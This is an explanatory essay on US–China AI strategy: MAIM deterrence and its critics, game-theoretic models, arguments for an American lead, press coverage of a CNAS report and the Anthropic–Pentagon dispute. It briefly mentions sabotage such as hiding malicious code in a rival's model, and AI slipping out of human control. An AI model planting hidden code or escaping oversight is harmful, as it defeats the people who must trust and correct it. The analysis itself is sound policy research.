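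Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, later made a rough estimate of the prediction's probability. He assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur, though the reasoning also applies to other pairs of countries and may fit Russia best, since Russia has less hope of competing. Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If both happen, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance of the whole sequence.

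Each step could fail for several reasons. Even a superintelligence might struggle to disable every Chinese warhead, because their control systems can be cut off from outside networks. A few dozen surviving missiles would be enough to deter an attack. China might decide to copy American models instead of sabotaging them. American leaders might dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff, since China has issued many "final warnings" that it did not act on. These percentages are one researcher's guesses and concern a delay of six months or more. Delaney leaves open whether the resulting standoff would last the years or decades that safe development might take.

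Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that MAIM is the default. He thinks a government would be deterred only if it believed that superintelligence was near, that a rival believed this too, and that the rival would escalate until it either stopped the project or started a total war. He notes that North Korea bet correctly that nobody would go far enough to stop it from getting the bomb, even though a nuclear weapon is much easier to recognize than a superintelligence.

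A person can accept the prediction and still reject the recommendation. If China is likely to attack American data centers, the United States could leave them exposed and negotiate a joint slowdown. Or it could bury them, spread training across many sites and threaten severe retaliation. Delaney describes both policies and says the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would improve the odds of controlling superintelligence, and how a future shared with China compares with one that America dominates. Research on verification seems worthwhile to him under either policy.

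### What the threat has to achieve

A small model can show how likely sabotage has to be before it deters anyone. The model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let V be the value of winning the race to superintelligence, and W the value of restraint. Let d be the chance that a rival detects the project, s the chance that sabotage then succeeds, and K the extra cost of being sabotaged, beyond losing the prize. Sabotage stops the project with probability ds, so a state that maximizes its expected payoff will race if

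(1 − ds)V − dsK > W.

Suppose V is 100, K is 20 and W is 50. If the rival has an even chance of noticing the project (d = 0.5) and its sabotage works 60 percent of the time (s = 0.6), ds is 0.3. Racing is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64, which is more than 50, so the state races. If d rises to 0.9 and s to 0.8, ds is 0.72 and racing is worth 0.28 × 100 − 0.72 × 20 = 13.6, which is less than 50, so the state holds back.

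The two options are equal when ds = (V − W)/(V + K), which here is 50/120, or about 42 percent. On these numbers, deterrence doesn't need perfect spies or saboteurs, which is encouraging for MAIM, but the result depends heavily on assumptions that MAIM's critics dispute. The table keeps the more effective saboteur (d = 0.9, s = 0.8) and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Value of racing | Value of restraint | Does the state race? |
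|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 50 | No |
| The prize is worth 1,000 | 265.6 | 50 | Yes |
| Restraint is worth only 10, because the state expects its rival to cheat | 13.6 | 10 | Yes |
| The state can rebuild after sabotage and still gain 60 percent of the prize | 56.8 | 50 | Yes |
| The rival dares to attack only half the projects it detects | 56.8 | 50 | Yes |
| Sabotage costs 200, because it includes attacks on other targets | −116 | 50 | No |

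The model treats a government as a single calculating actor, but the United States, with its private AI companies, is not one. It also leaves out caution. Leaders who hate losing a huge investment might hold back even when the expected payoff favors racing, which would make MAIM more effective. Fear of the technology itself would help more. A state that saw a one in four chance of losing control, and counted that as a loss of 100, would value the gamble at only 50, so it would gain nothing by racing even if nobody threatened it.

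### Unclear red lines

A threat deters only if the other side has some idea of what would trigger it. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty, argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that MAIM's main weakness is the lack of a clear trigger. The obvious red line is a recursion, but AI systems take over research gradually. A country could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic that strategists call salami slicing. There is no good earlier line either. A model that gets better at programming in general also gets better at AI research, its developers can't predict by how much, and they can improve it further after training.

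Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AI systems building the next generation without human help is a clear enough case for disruption, and that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness around it. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have never defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments can also clarify their red lines through talks or, if talks fail, through small acts of sabotage. Delaney argues similarly that Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot.

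Everyone can recognize a blackout or a jet over Estonia, but a data center running a recursion may look from outside much like one serving ordinary customers. This reply therefore shows that a red line can be somewhat imprecise, but it doesn't solve the problem of detecting a violation.

Hendrycks and Khoja also don't address a problem with the power grid example. If fear of a nuclear response keeps China from attacking the American grid, it may keep China from attacking American data centers too. Wildeford and Delaney had already made this point, citing the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which allowed for a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. MAIM requires sabotage that can stop a project without its owner treating it as the start of a war.

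### Poor visibility

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that watching a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, and his center funds it. In a reply to Arnold and others, also in AI Frontiers, he and Khoja agree that poor visibility is dangerous but say it would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence. They add that MAIM at least includes a plan to improve visibility by checking where chips are and inspecting data centers.

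According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because the threat is only credible if the state can already tell when its rival has crossed the line, which is what it wants the inspections for. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as assets unrelated to dangerous AI, but he calls that a kind of blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

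Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states can break the circle by starting with ordinary espionage. Intelligence services already spy on foreign AI companies, and states could rely on that at first and add formal verification later. This is plausible as long as the companies are easy to spy on. However, a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear its rivals' projects will presumably also want to protect its own. Baker and colleagues doubted that technical verification would soon be hard to evade, so better security could cut off the spying before verification is reliable enough to replace it.

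False alarms, which the simple model leaves out, may be an even bigger problem than missed projects. If rivals might sabotage a state that is holding back, restraint is worth less to that state, which lowers W in the model and makes racing more attractive. Bad intelligence could therefore weaken deterrence even if it never caused a war.

### Fast progress

Abecassis also warns that a recursion might happen too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that his scenario takes days to weeks, while most projections allow months to years. They add that if those projections are wrong, governments could use the same inspections to enforce an earlier red line with a wider margin of safety.

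Mazarr makes nearly the opposite objection. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others. He also expects it to take years to turn into military power, because people will still have to test discoveries and manufacture weapons. In that case, no single moment would threaten a rival with total defeat, so nothing would justify an attack.

MAIM therefore suits only a middle range of speeds of AI progress. Delaney notes that if progress is too fast, China will notice too late, and if it is too slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead to be worth sabotaging. He thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. But a government would have to decide whether to attack before it knew how fast the takeoff would be, and confident experts would probably disagree about that.

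### Recoverable damage

Even if a rival finds the project in time and sabotages it, developers can often return to the last good copy of the model, because they monitor training closely and save copies as they go. Destroying the hardware does more lasting damage but is harder to do thoroughly. Abecassis says that even Stuxnet, which many regard as the great success of cyber sabotage, probably affected only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware may be more varied than the centrifuges, belong to different operators, and be easy to switch off once someone notices an attack.

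He has also taken part in tabletop exercises, called Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, in which players act for governments and AI companies. Players for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret. Both sides slowed down, but he had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even kinetic strikes halted AI development. He acknowledges that this is a limited sample, and players may take losses more lightly than real governments would. Still, the pattern fits poorly with the theory that fear of sabotage would stop the race.

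The political scientist Iskander Rehman, with Karl Mueller and Mazarr, made a related argument in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They wrote that a state that halts its program loses about as much as one whose program is destroyed by a rival. If so, a state may as well race. In the model, this means setting both W and K to zero, which makes racing the better choice whenever sabotage has any chance of failing.

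Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. It might choose safer methods if its opponents tied their threats to the riskiest ones. If it continued anyway, other states would have proof of its intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

The first two effects are real but modest. A more promising reply is that a delay matters more than it seems, because the danger comes from the gap between the two countries, and a few months may be enough for the country that is behind to catch up. Some damage may also be hard to repair. Delaney suggests that China could hide malicious code in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and the Americans might then hesitate to trust the model with military tasks.

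The "sober next steps" are more worrying. Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens enough harm to make the project not worth pursuing. Sabotage that only delays a project is weak denial, so a state would have to threaten more than the project itself, as in the last row of the table, where a penalty of 200 keeps the rival from racing. In the real world, a penalty that large would mean attacks on a nuclear power's economy or armed forces.

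### Pressure to strike first

Rehman and his co-authors thought the worst effect of MAIM would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia. States would have reason to act early, on weaker evidence, because a rival might hide its project or move it underground while they waited. The rival might also reach superintelligence first, and could then perhaps block the attack.

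Better protection could make this pressure worse. The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* allows a crisis to start with mild measures, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only missiles would be left, "resulting in a dangerously unstable situation". A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a different way of going first, in which a country rushes to launch an AGI it knows to be unsafe because it is more afraid that the other side will launch one sooner.

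Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these dangers but blame the race to superintelligence for them. They argue that even without MAIM, countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might prefer outright war to certain defeat. A known escalation ladder, regular talks and inspections would give frightened governments other options before they reached that point. They also reject Rehman's description of the threats as "unilateral and coercive", because they see a state that sabotages a rival's bid for total dominance as defending itself against an aggressor. International law doesn't yet support this view, since a training run is not an armed attack. But they note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they expect norms to change as officials come to understand the stakes.

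Their defense works only if states would attack one another's AI projects anyway, since a more orderly version of that conflict would then be an improvement. Otherwise, teaching states to see a rival's data center as a mortal threat may create the danger it was supposed to control. There is little evidence that states would attack. In April 2025 Abecassis asked why, apart from export controls, nobody could yet observe states threatening or sabotaging AI projects to stop progress. In an essay from early 2026, Mazarr judged that neither American nor Chinese leaders seemed to expect a sudden strategic defeat. Both could have missed secret sabotage, and opinions may change quickly once one country pulls ahead. But the recommendation depends on a prediction that Delaney, who takes it seriously, considers about 25% likely.

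### Formal models and other proposals

RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) use game theory to study the race in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of haste, both tend to accelerate. When the perceived risks are larger, they may still race, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. Neither country can sabotage the other, so the model describes the problem that MAIM is supposed to solve but does not test MAIM itself.

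Root (2026) includes sabotage as an option in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his simplest game, the United States and China would have the most economic growth if they cooperated, but the dominant equilibrium is for both to sabotage. Repeating the game adds to the instability, although repetition often helps players cooperate in other games. Preemptive strikes and the prospect of "wonder weapons" add to it too. Conditions for cooperation begin to appear only when he includes dangers that build up for both sides, such as misuse and loss of control.

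These results offer some support for the prediction that states will sabotage each other. They offer less support for the hope that threats alone will be enough, since sabotage actually happens in Root's first game, while a successful MAIM regime would rarely need it. As with the small model above, different payoffs could change the outcome. Still, cooperation becomes possible in his model when the players share a danger, which is closer to the reasoning behind a treaty than to a balance of threats.

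Abecassis would keep deterrence but move the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Other countries can observe these more easily than a recursion and would have far more time to react. However, everyone would give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. The change would also make MAIM much closer to the treaty he later helped draft.

Strategists at RAND proposed protecting AI projects from attack, which is almost the reverse of MAIM's advice to leave data centers exposed. Under Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would disperse, hide and protect those projects so that an attack would achieve little. The United States would also have to keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI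 Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, without disrupting American progress. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, this is probably the safer course. It is much less reassuring to anyone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly, because a promise not to interfere would protect a reckless project as well as a careful one.

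## Keeping an American lead as a safety policy

Some people who worry about catastrophe from AI want the United States, or a group of democracies centered on it, to stay well ahead of China, because they think a country with a comfortable lead can be careful without falling behind. They don't want a worldwide halt or a standoff in which great powers threaten one another's data centers. The best-known versions of this argument come from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Neither calls for bombing data centers, but both rely on American power to get other countries to agree.

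### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people until the company fired him in April 2024. That June he published *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on the race to superintelligence, and he went on to run an investment fund that bets on AI. His argument for an American lead has five premises:

1. Whoever gets superintelligence first will have a decisive military advantage.
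2. China is capable of getting it first.
3. A dictatorship with superintelligence could make its rule permanent and extend it abroad.
4. In a close race neither side can afford caution, but a country that is well ahead can slow down when the work becomes dangerous.
5. No safety treaty between closely matched rivals would hold.

He concludes that the United States and its allies must build a "healthy lead" and then use it to make the rest of the world follow safety rules.

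To support the first premise, Aschenbrenner points to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, yet the American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He attributes this to a lead of 20 or 30 years in military technology. Because superintelligence would speed up research so much, he thinks a lead of one to three years in AI could produce a similar gap in weapons. It might even let the leader find and disable a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

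Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that China could build faster than the United States and steal what it had not invented. Over ten years, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He admired the American export controls on chips but doubted that they would be enough. By his figures, making an AI chip, including its memory and packaging, costs less than 20 percent of what Nvidia charges for it, and chips account for 50 to 60 percent of the cost of a data center. Manufacturing is therefore at most 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 percent, of the total. If China's less advanced factories tripled that part of the bill, the data center would cost at most 24 percent more. This calculation covers only price, and Aschenbrenner acknowledged that nobody knew how many such chips China could make. But it explains why he worried more about theft. An AI company that lets spies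 copy its algorithms or its finished model loses its lead, even if the thief can buy few chips.

The fourth premise makes this a safety argument, and a reader can accept it without sharing Aschenbrenner's view of China. He thinks developers may need to stop for six months during very rapid AI progress, or spend a large share of their computing power on research into controlling AI. He says they could "cash in" part of a two-year lead to do this, but would not dare with a lead of only two months.

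But a lead does not guarantee that the extra time will go to safety work. A president who believed the first premise would be tempted to spend the two years on weapons, and companies would be tempted to spend them on products. The argument depends on a leader who fears losing control of AI at least as much as losing to China, and being ahead does not produce that fear.

Aschenbrenner argues against a treaty by comparing it with nuclear arms control. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated could not have gained much. If both had cut to zero, the first to rebuild would have dominated the other. He thinks an agreement made when superintelligence is close would be like an agreement at zero, because a few months of secret work could decide the outcome. This is a serious objection to the treaty Scher and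 colleagues drafted. They could answer that their limits would stop development long before that point, so a cheater would need much longer and inspectors would have a chance to notice. How much longer depends on whether governments can also slow the spread of better algorithms, which is the hardest part of the treaty to enforce.

### The deal after victory

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". His model is nuclear nonproliferation, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. He describes that system as "ultimately underwritten by American military power". This is as close as he comes to proposing military enforcement, and he does not say what would trigger an attack or who the target would be.

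Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the enforcer would have superintelligence and decide how much of it others may have, whereas Yudkowsky's ban also binds the countries that enforce it. This difference matters more than the vagueness of Aschenbrenner's plan about force.

In Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the Americans would win. They would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept limits on dangerous uses. Aschenbrenner hopes the offer would also prevent a last-minute attack on Western AI projects. In a footnote, he predicts that countries falling behind will have a strong incentive to disable the leader's computing clusters before it is too late, which is close to the prediction behind MAIM. But China would have to trust the promise of a country that, by his own account,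 could disarm it, and he doesn't explain what would make the Americans keep their word.

The two-year lead in this plan comes from Aschenbrenner, who was a private citizen when he gave "say 2 years" as a rough figure for the time needed to deal with the dangers. He separately proposed offering a deal once an American victory had become clear. People sometimes combine the two ideas and present them as government policy, saying that Washington wants a two-year lead before it will negotiate. That claim doesn't fit events in 2026 either. In May, President Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks, although the research group Epoch AI put the American lead at only a matter of months.

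### Amodei's coalition

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about what AI could do for medicine, poverty and mental health. Its section on peace and government argues for a lead, more out of worry about tyranny than about accidents. Amodei sees no reason to expect AI to favor democracy by itself, since it can also improve propaganda and surveillance. If autocracies got powerful AI first, they might use it to dominate other countries and their own people. He therefore proposes an "entente" in which democracies would secure their chip supply, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries.

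The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority, which Amodei called the stick, and would offer a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the holdouts would eventually be better off accepting the same terms than competing with a stronger opponent. The plan relies on military power, since one reason for holdouts to give in is that they would lose a fight. But Amodei did not propose attacking countries that refused, which would instead fall further behind.

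His more specific requests have been about trade. In January 2025 he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, called for strong export controls in *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), published in The Wall Street Journal. That December Chhabra (2025), who works on national security for Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most important factor within American control that could let China catch up. He added that Anthropic had stopped serving companies majority-owned by firms based in China, wherever those companies are located. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* makes a similar case for democracies as a group, arguing that their main task now is to avoid squandering their advantage in computing power.

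Export controls are coercive, but customs officers and prosecutors enforce them, not soldiers. The controls also reach well beyond American territory. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how the controls of October 2022 drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will, and how both still resist parts of them. Their resistance is awkward for a strategy based on an alliance. Anthropic gains commercially when its Chinese competitors can't buy chips, so its argument also serves its own interest, though the argument could still be right.

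*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, roughly 2 percent of the American economy, and that the world total will be close to $1 trillion. It calls on democracies to use a narrow window of time to pull ahead together. A democratic lead can differ from an American one, because a data center in an allied country strengthens the coalition but leaves Washington with less control over that data center.

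### Slowing down while ahead

By 2026 Amodei's emphasis had changed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he listed chip export controls among earlier requests that no longer went far enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer and that companies must improve their models more slowly. He still believed that holding back altogether would leave AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers", but he now gave equal weight to the recklessness of building too fast.

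*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed that the law require leading AI companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their labs. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The essay opposed a general pause. Under these proposals, the American government would regulate its own companies, and none of the measures involves force abroad.

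The six-month lead that Scher and colleagues estimated would leave little room for Aschenbrenner's idea of cashing in a lead. Two waits of 90 days or three of 60 would use it up if each delayed American progress by its full length and China did not wait at all. In practice a company would do other useful work during each wait, so it would lose less time. But the calculation shows why someone who wants American companies to slow down may also want to keep chips from China, and why an agreement under which both countries slowed down would be worth more than either policy alone.

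### The CNAS report and its headlines

In September 2026, several news sites reported that a former official wanted to bomb Chinese data centers. They were writing about *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report on how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China. Jacob Stokes published it on August 27 through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where he is deputy director of the Indo-Pacific program. Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama White House, is a security analyst who studies China and Taiwan, not an AI-risk researcher.

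Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is near or already exists, and asks what each government would then do. Loss of control is one of five ways he thinks AI could change the balance of power. The others are economic growth, influence over information, new weapons and political effects at home.

He ends with nine recommendations. The one that prompted the headlines is that the United States should hold a scenario exercise "to test when and how" it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. None of the recommendations is to carry out or threaten a strike.

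The body of the report includes bombing among the options for an intervention. Stokes considers diplomacy, espionage, sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, and attacks with conventional weapons, including preventive ones before China has AGI. He notes that a bombing would cross a threshold that neither country has crossed. According to Developpez's *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires* (2026), he calls it the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. The online summary mentions none of this, and at least one reader who checked it accused the press of inventing the quotations.

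Stokes went somewhat further at an online event on September 3. He said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures, just as an earlier generation of officials had learned the science of nuclear weapons and worked backwards from it to policy. He was still calling for preparation, but he wanted agencies to start work now, whereas an exercise could end with everyone agreeing that the idea was terrible.

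The coverage began with the South China Morning Post, and The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) carried the same headline. The headline is defensible because Stokes does want the government to consider strikes, but it omits that he lists them as the worst of several options. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, added an urgency that is not in the recommendation. Wilkins also wrote that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable, and combined the spoken remark about nuclear weapons with a sentence from the report as if both came from the same text.

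*Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) falsely presents the option as an instruction from Stokes. The entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), is also false. Its AI-written summary attributes the supposed proposal to CNAS, which takes no institutional positions on policy, and adds that it is "widely criticized as reckless". The word "reckless" may come from a single critic, the arms analyst William Hartung, who told the South China Morning Post that striking data centers because of their possible future use would be "the height of recklessness".

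The phrase "former Obama official" is accurate, but it makes a report by Stokes, a private analyst, sound official nearly ten years after he left government. That impression may have influenced the reaction in China. SETN's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」* (2026), from Taiwan, reported that Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, responded that China would retaliate with missiles against the American mainland. SETN also described the measures as a way to keep the technology from getting out of control, which makes Stokes sound like an AI-safety advocate, although the aim in most of the coverage and in the report's own recommendation is to stop China.

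Wilkins made a similar connection by mentioning that Yudkowsky had been the first to suggest bombing data centers. Stokes and Yudkowsky both wrote about airstrikes, but in Stokes's scenario the United States would attack its main rival while its own companies carried on, which Yudkowsky's proposal forbids.

The exercise could still do harm, because officials who rehearse an attack may come to see it as a normal option, and the other side may hear about the rehearsal. But governments plan for many wars they hope to avoid, and an exercise is an easy way to find out that a strike wouldn't work. The idea isn't new. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes six runs of a game in which participants advise the president after learning that China has started a $200 billion program to reach AGI within twelve months.

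| Text | What it asks of governments | Place of military force |
|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Protect AI labs from spies, build clusters at home, later set safety rules for other countries | Stands behind the rules, with no trigger or target given |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Deny chips to adversaries, share benefits with supporters | Superiority as a reason for holdouts to give in |
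| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* | Test models, block risky training, require waits | None |
| *Superpowers and AGI* | Track China's progress, rehearse an intervention, keep talking | One option to study, and the most dangerous |

### Whether a lead can be measured or used

Chivvis and Kahl (2025), in a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, asked what it would mean to beat China in AI. The United States could have the best model while China puts slightly worse ones into more factories, or have more chips while China has more robots. A country that doesn't know which of these matters can't tell whether it has a two-year lead or none, or when it is safe to slow down.

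Stokes adds that AGI would not turn into power automatically. A state would have to find tasks that the system does well and more cheaply than the alternatives, then reorganize its economy or armed forces around them, and it might fail. He also doubts that China is racing toward AGI in the way Americans imagine. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the guiding goal of the Chinese AI community, as it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be.

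Aschenbrenner would reply that the advantage need not be godlike. American forces beat Iraq in the Gulf War with better sensors and guided bombs, and superhuman hacking might work without any new factories. The Gulf War is weaker support than he suggests, however, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons and the coalition had spent decades building its weapons and training people to use them. A country two years ahead in AI research has designs and perhaps a few prototypes. He expects robots to close that gap by building weapons very quickly, but his argument then depends on that prediction as well.

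If Stokes is right, an American lead is less necessary. China would have less reason to race if it didn't expect to be conquered by the first AGI, and the Americans could slow down without risking their survival. A lead is very valuable if Aschenbrenner is right, but then China has every reason to prevent one.

### Whether the rival speeds up

One objection is that talk of winning makes the race worse. *Please Don't Win the AI Race*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that American secrecy and preparations for AI-powered armed forces are creating a situation where the losing side might prefer war to submission. Even without a war, each country's effort to get ahead gives the other a reason to hurry.

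Aschenbrenner would answer that China will race whatever Americans say, because it will see for itself what AI can do. But the signs he expects to alert the Chinese government include trillion-dollar computing clusters and a growing consensus that AGI is close, and Americans would produce many of these signs by following his advice. And if Stokes has described Beijing correctly, it has not fully decided what to do, so American behavior could still influence it.

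Extending a lead can leave less time for safety work if it also makes the rival speed up. Suppose a rival is six months behind and would need six months to catch up if the leader stopped. An all-out American effort stretches the gap to eight months, but frightens the rival into working one and a half times as fast. If the leader then stops to make its systems safe, the rival catches up in 8/1.5, or about 5.3 months, which is less time than the leader had before the effort. In general, a policy that lengthens the lead from L to L′ and speeds up the rival by a factor r adds time for safety work only if L′/L is greater than r. The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody has measured r.

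Export controls look better on this test than speeches about victory, because a chip shortage gives the rival a motive to work harder but also slows it down directly. In the January 2026 essay that SiliconANGLE (2026) summarized, Amodei argued that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that there was no reason to give its AI industry "a giant boost" in the years that matter most. That argument doesn't depend on how aggressive China is. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed with Amodei about the controls but thought his "aggressively adversarial framing" would not lead to good outcomes. He also regretted that Amodei had in effect committed himself to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead anyway.

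Mowshowitz's combination of strict export controls and calmer language is probably the best version of the policy. But Chinese officials respond to losing chips as well as to rhetoric, and politicians will usually find it easier to pass controls by talking about beating China.

### Inviting in the security state

Someone also has to control such a lead. Aschenbrenner wrote that American AI labs have a duty to work with the military and the intelligence agencies, and in another essay of the same series he expected the government to be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also described how a dictator with superintelligence could command robot soldiers and police so obedient that nobody could ever overthrow him. That is a reason to hesitate, because an elected president could command such forces too. Aschenbrenner relied on the American constitution to prevent the abuse, while Amodei,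 in the essay that SiliconANGLE summarized, wanted new laws to protect civil liberties and great caution with autonomous weapons.

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested such caution in early 2026. Anthropic had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025, and the military was using its model, Claude, on classified networks. The Pentagon now wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved.

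Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. If it didn't, he might label it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally applies to suppliers linked to foreign adversaries, or compel it under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. After he refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced the label, and OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation during the case.

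Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either of the forbidden uses. They also argued, reasonably, that an elected government, not a contractor, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Few people would want a missile manufacturer to be able to veto targets. Anthropic answered that the law had not caught up with AI. For example, agencies can legally buy a great deal of data about citizens, and AI can combine it into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Anthropic added that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own.

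Whoever was right about the contract, the case bears on the premise that a democracy can safely own superintelligence because its institutions restrain its leaders. The government used its power as a customer to punish Anthropic for insisting on limits, although Anthropic had argued for American superiority in AI as much as any company. A court then restrained the government, at least in part, as the premise implies. But the restraint took weeks, and Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be decisive in a race to superintelligence. Anthropic was also able to refuse because it owned the model, whereas nobody outside the government would be in a position to refuse in the government project Aschenbrenner expects.

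## Whether enforcement would start a war

Nobody has yet bombed a data center to stop an AI training run, so the strategic case for doing so depends on guesses about whether the attack would stop the project and whether it would start a nuclear war. An early critic, the pseudonymous titotal (2023), worked through both questions in *Nuclear brinksmanship is not a good AI x-risk strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum dated one day after Yudkowsky's TIME article ("x-risk" means existential risk). titotal concedes at the start that the policy may be reasonable for someone who thinks extinction is almost certain, but writes for the majority of the forum's readers, who think it much less likely.

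### An ultimatum from Beijing

titotal imagines that Xi Jinping becomes convinced AI threatens everyone's existence. He gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will bomb the data centers of Silicon Valley. titotal puts the chance of American compliance below 1 percent. Americans would suspect a bluff, and they would expect one concession to bring more ultimatums, from China and from anyone else who saw that the method worked. They would probably speed up their AI research, neglect safety and hide their data centers. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war, and the danger from AI would be no smaller than before.

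Reversing the roles is useful because American readers tend to imagine their own country doing the bombing. But the example is somewhat unfair to Yudkowsky, who proposed a treaty under which several countries would all stop their own training. titotal answers that this difference disappears once a nuclear power refuses to sign and ignores every other approach, and that is mostly right. Such a country would face more pressure than a single rival's ultimatum and have less reason to suspect a trick, but it would still be a nuclear power threatened with attack on its own soil.

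Several readers objected. RobertM wrote that a blackmailer keeps coming back for more, whereas the coalition would have no further demands once the data center was gone. But RobertM also doubted that today's governments would understand the threat that way. Daniel_Eth pointed out that nobody had proposed starting with bombs, and described escalating from polite requests through diplomacy and sanctions to military threats.

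titotal replied by comparing two treaties that are identical except that one includes a policy of bombing data centers in nuclear-armed countries. They differ only if a nuclear-armed country starts building and nothing milder has stopped it. Sanctions and diplomacy are available under both treaties, so their merits can't count in favor of the clause. This is a good way to isolate the disagreement, although it leaves out deterrence, because the clause might also keep some country from starting to build. titotal thinks a nuclear power would not believe the threat, with one exception. If an AI trained on a cluster like the one used for GPT-4 had already killed millions of people, both sides might regard such clusters as weapons, and the threat might then work.

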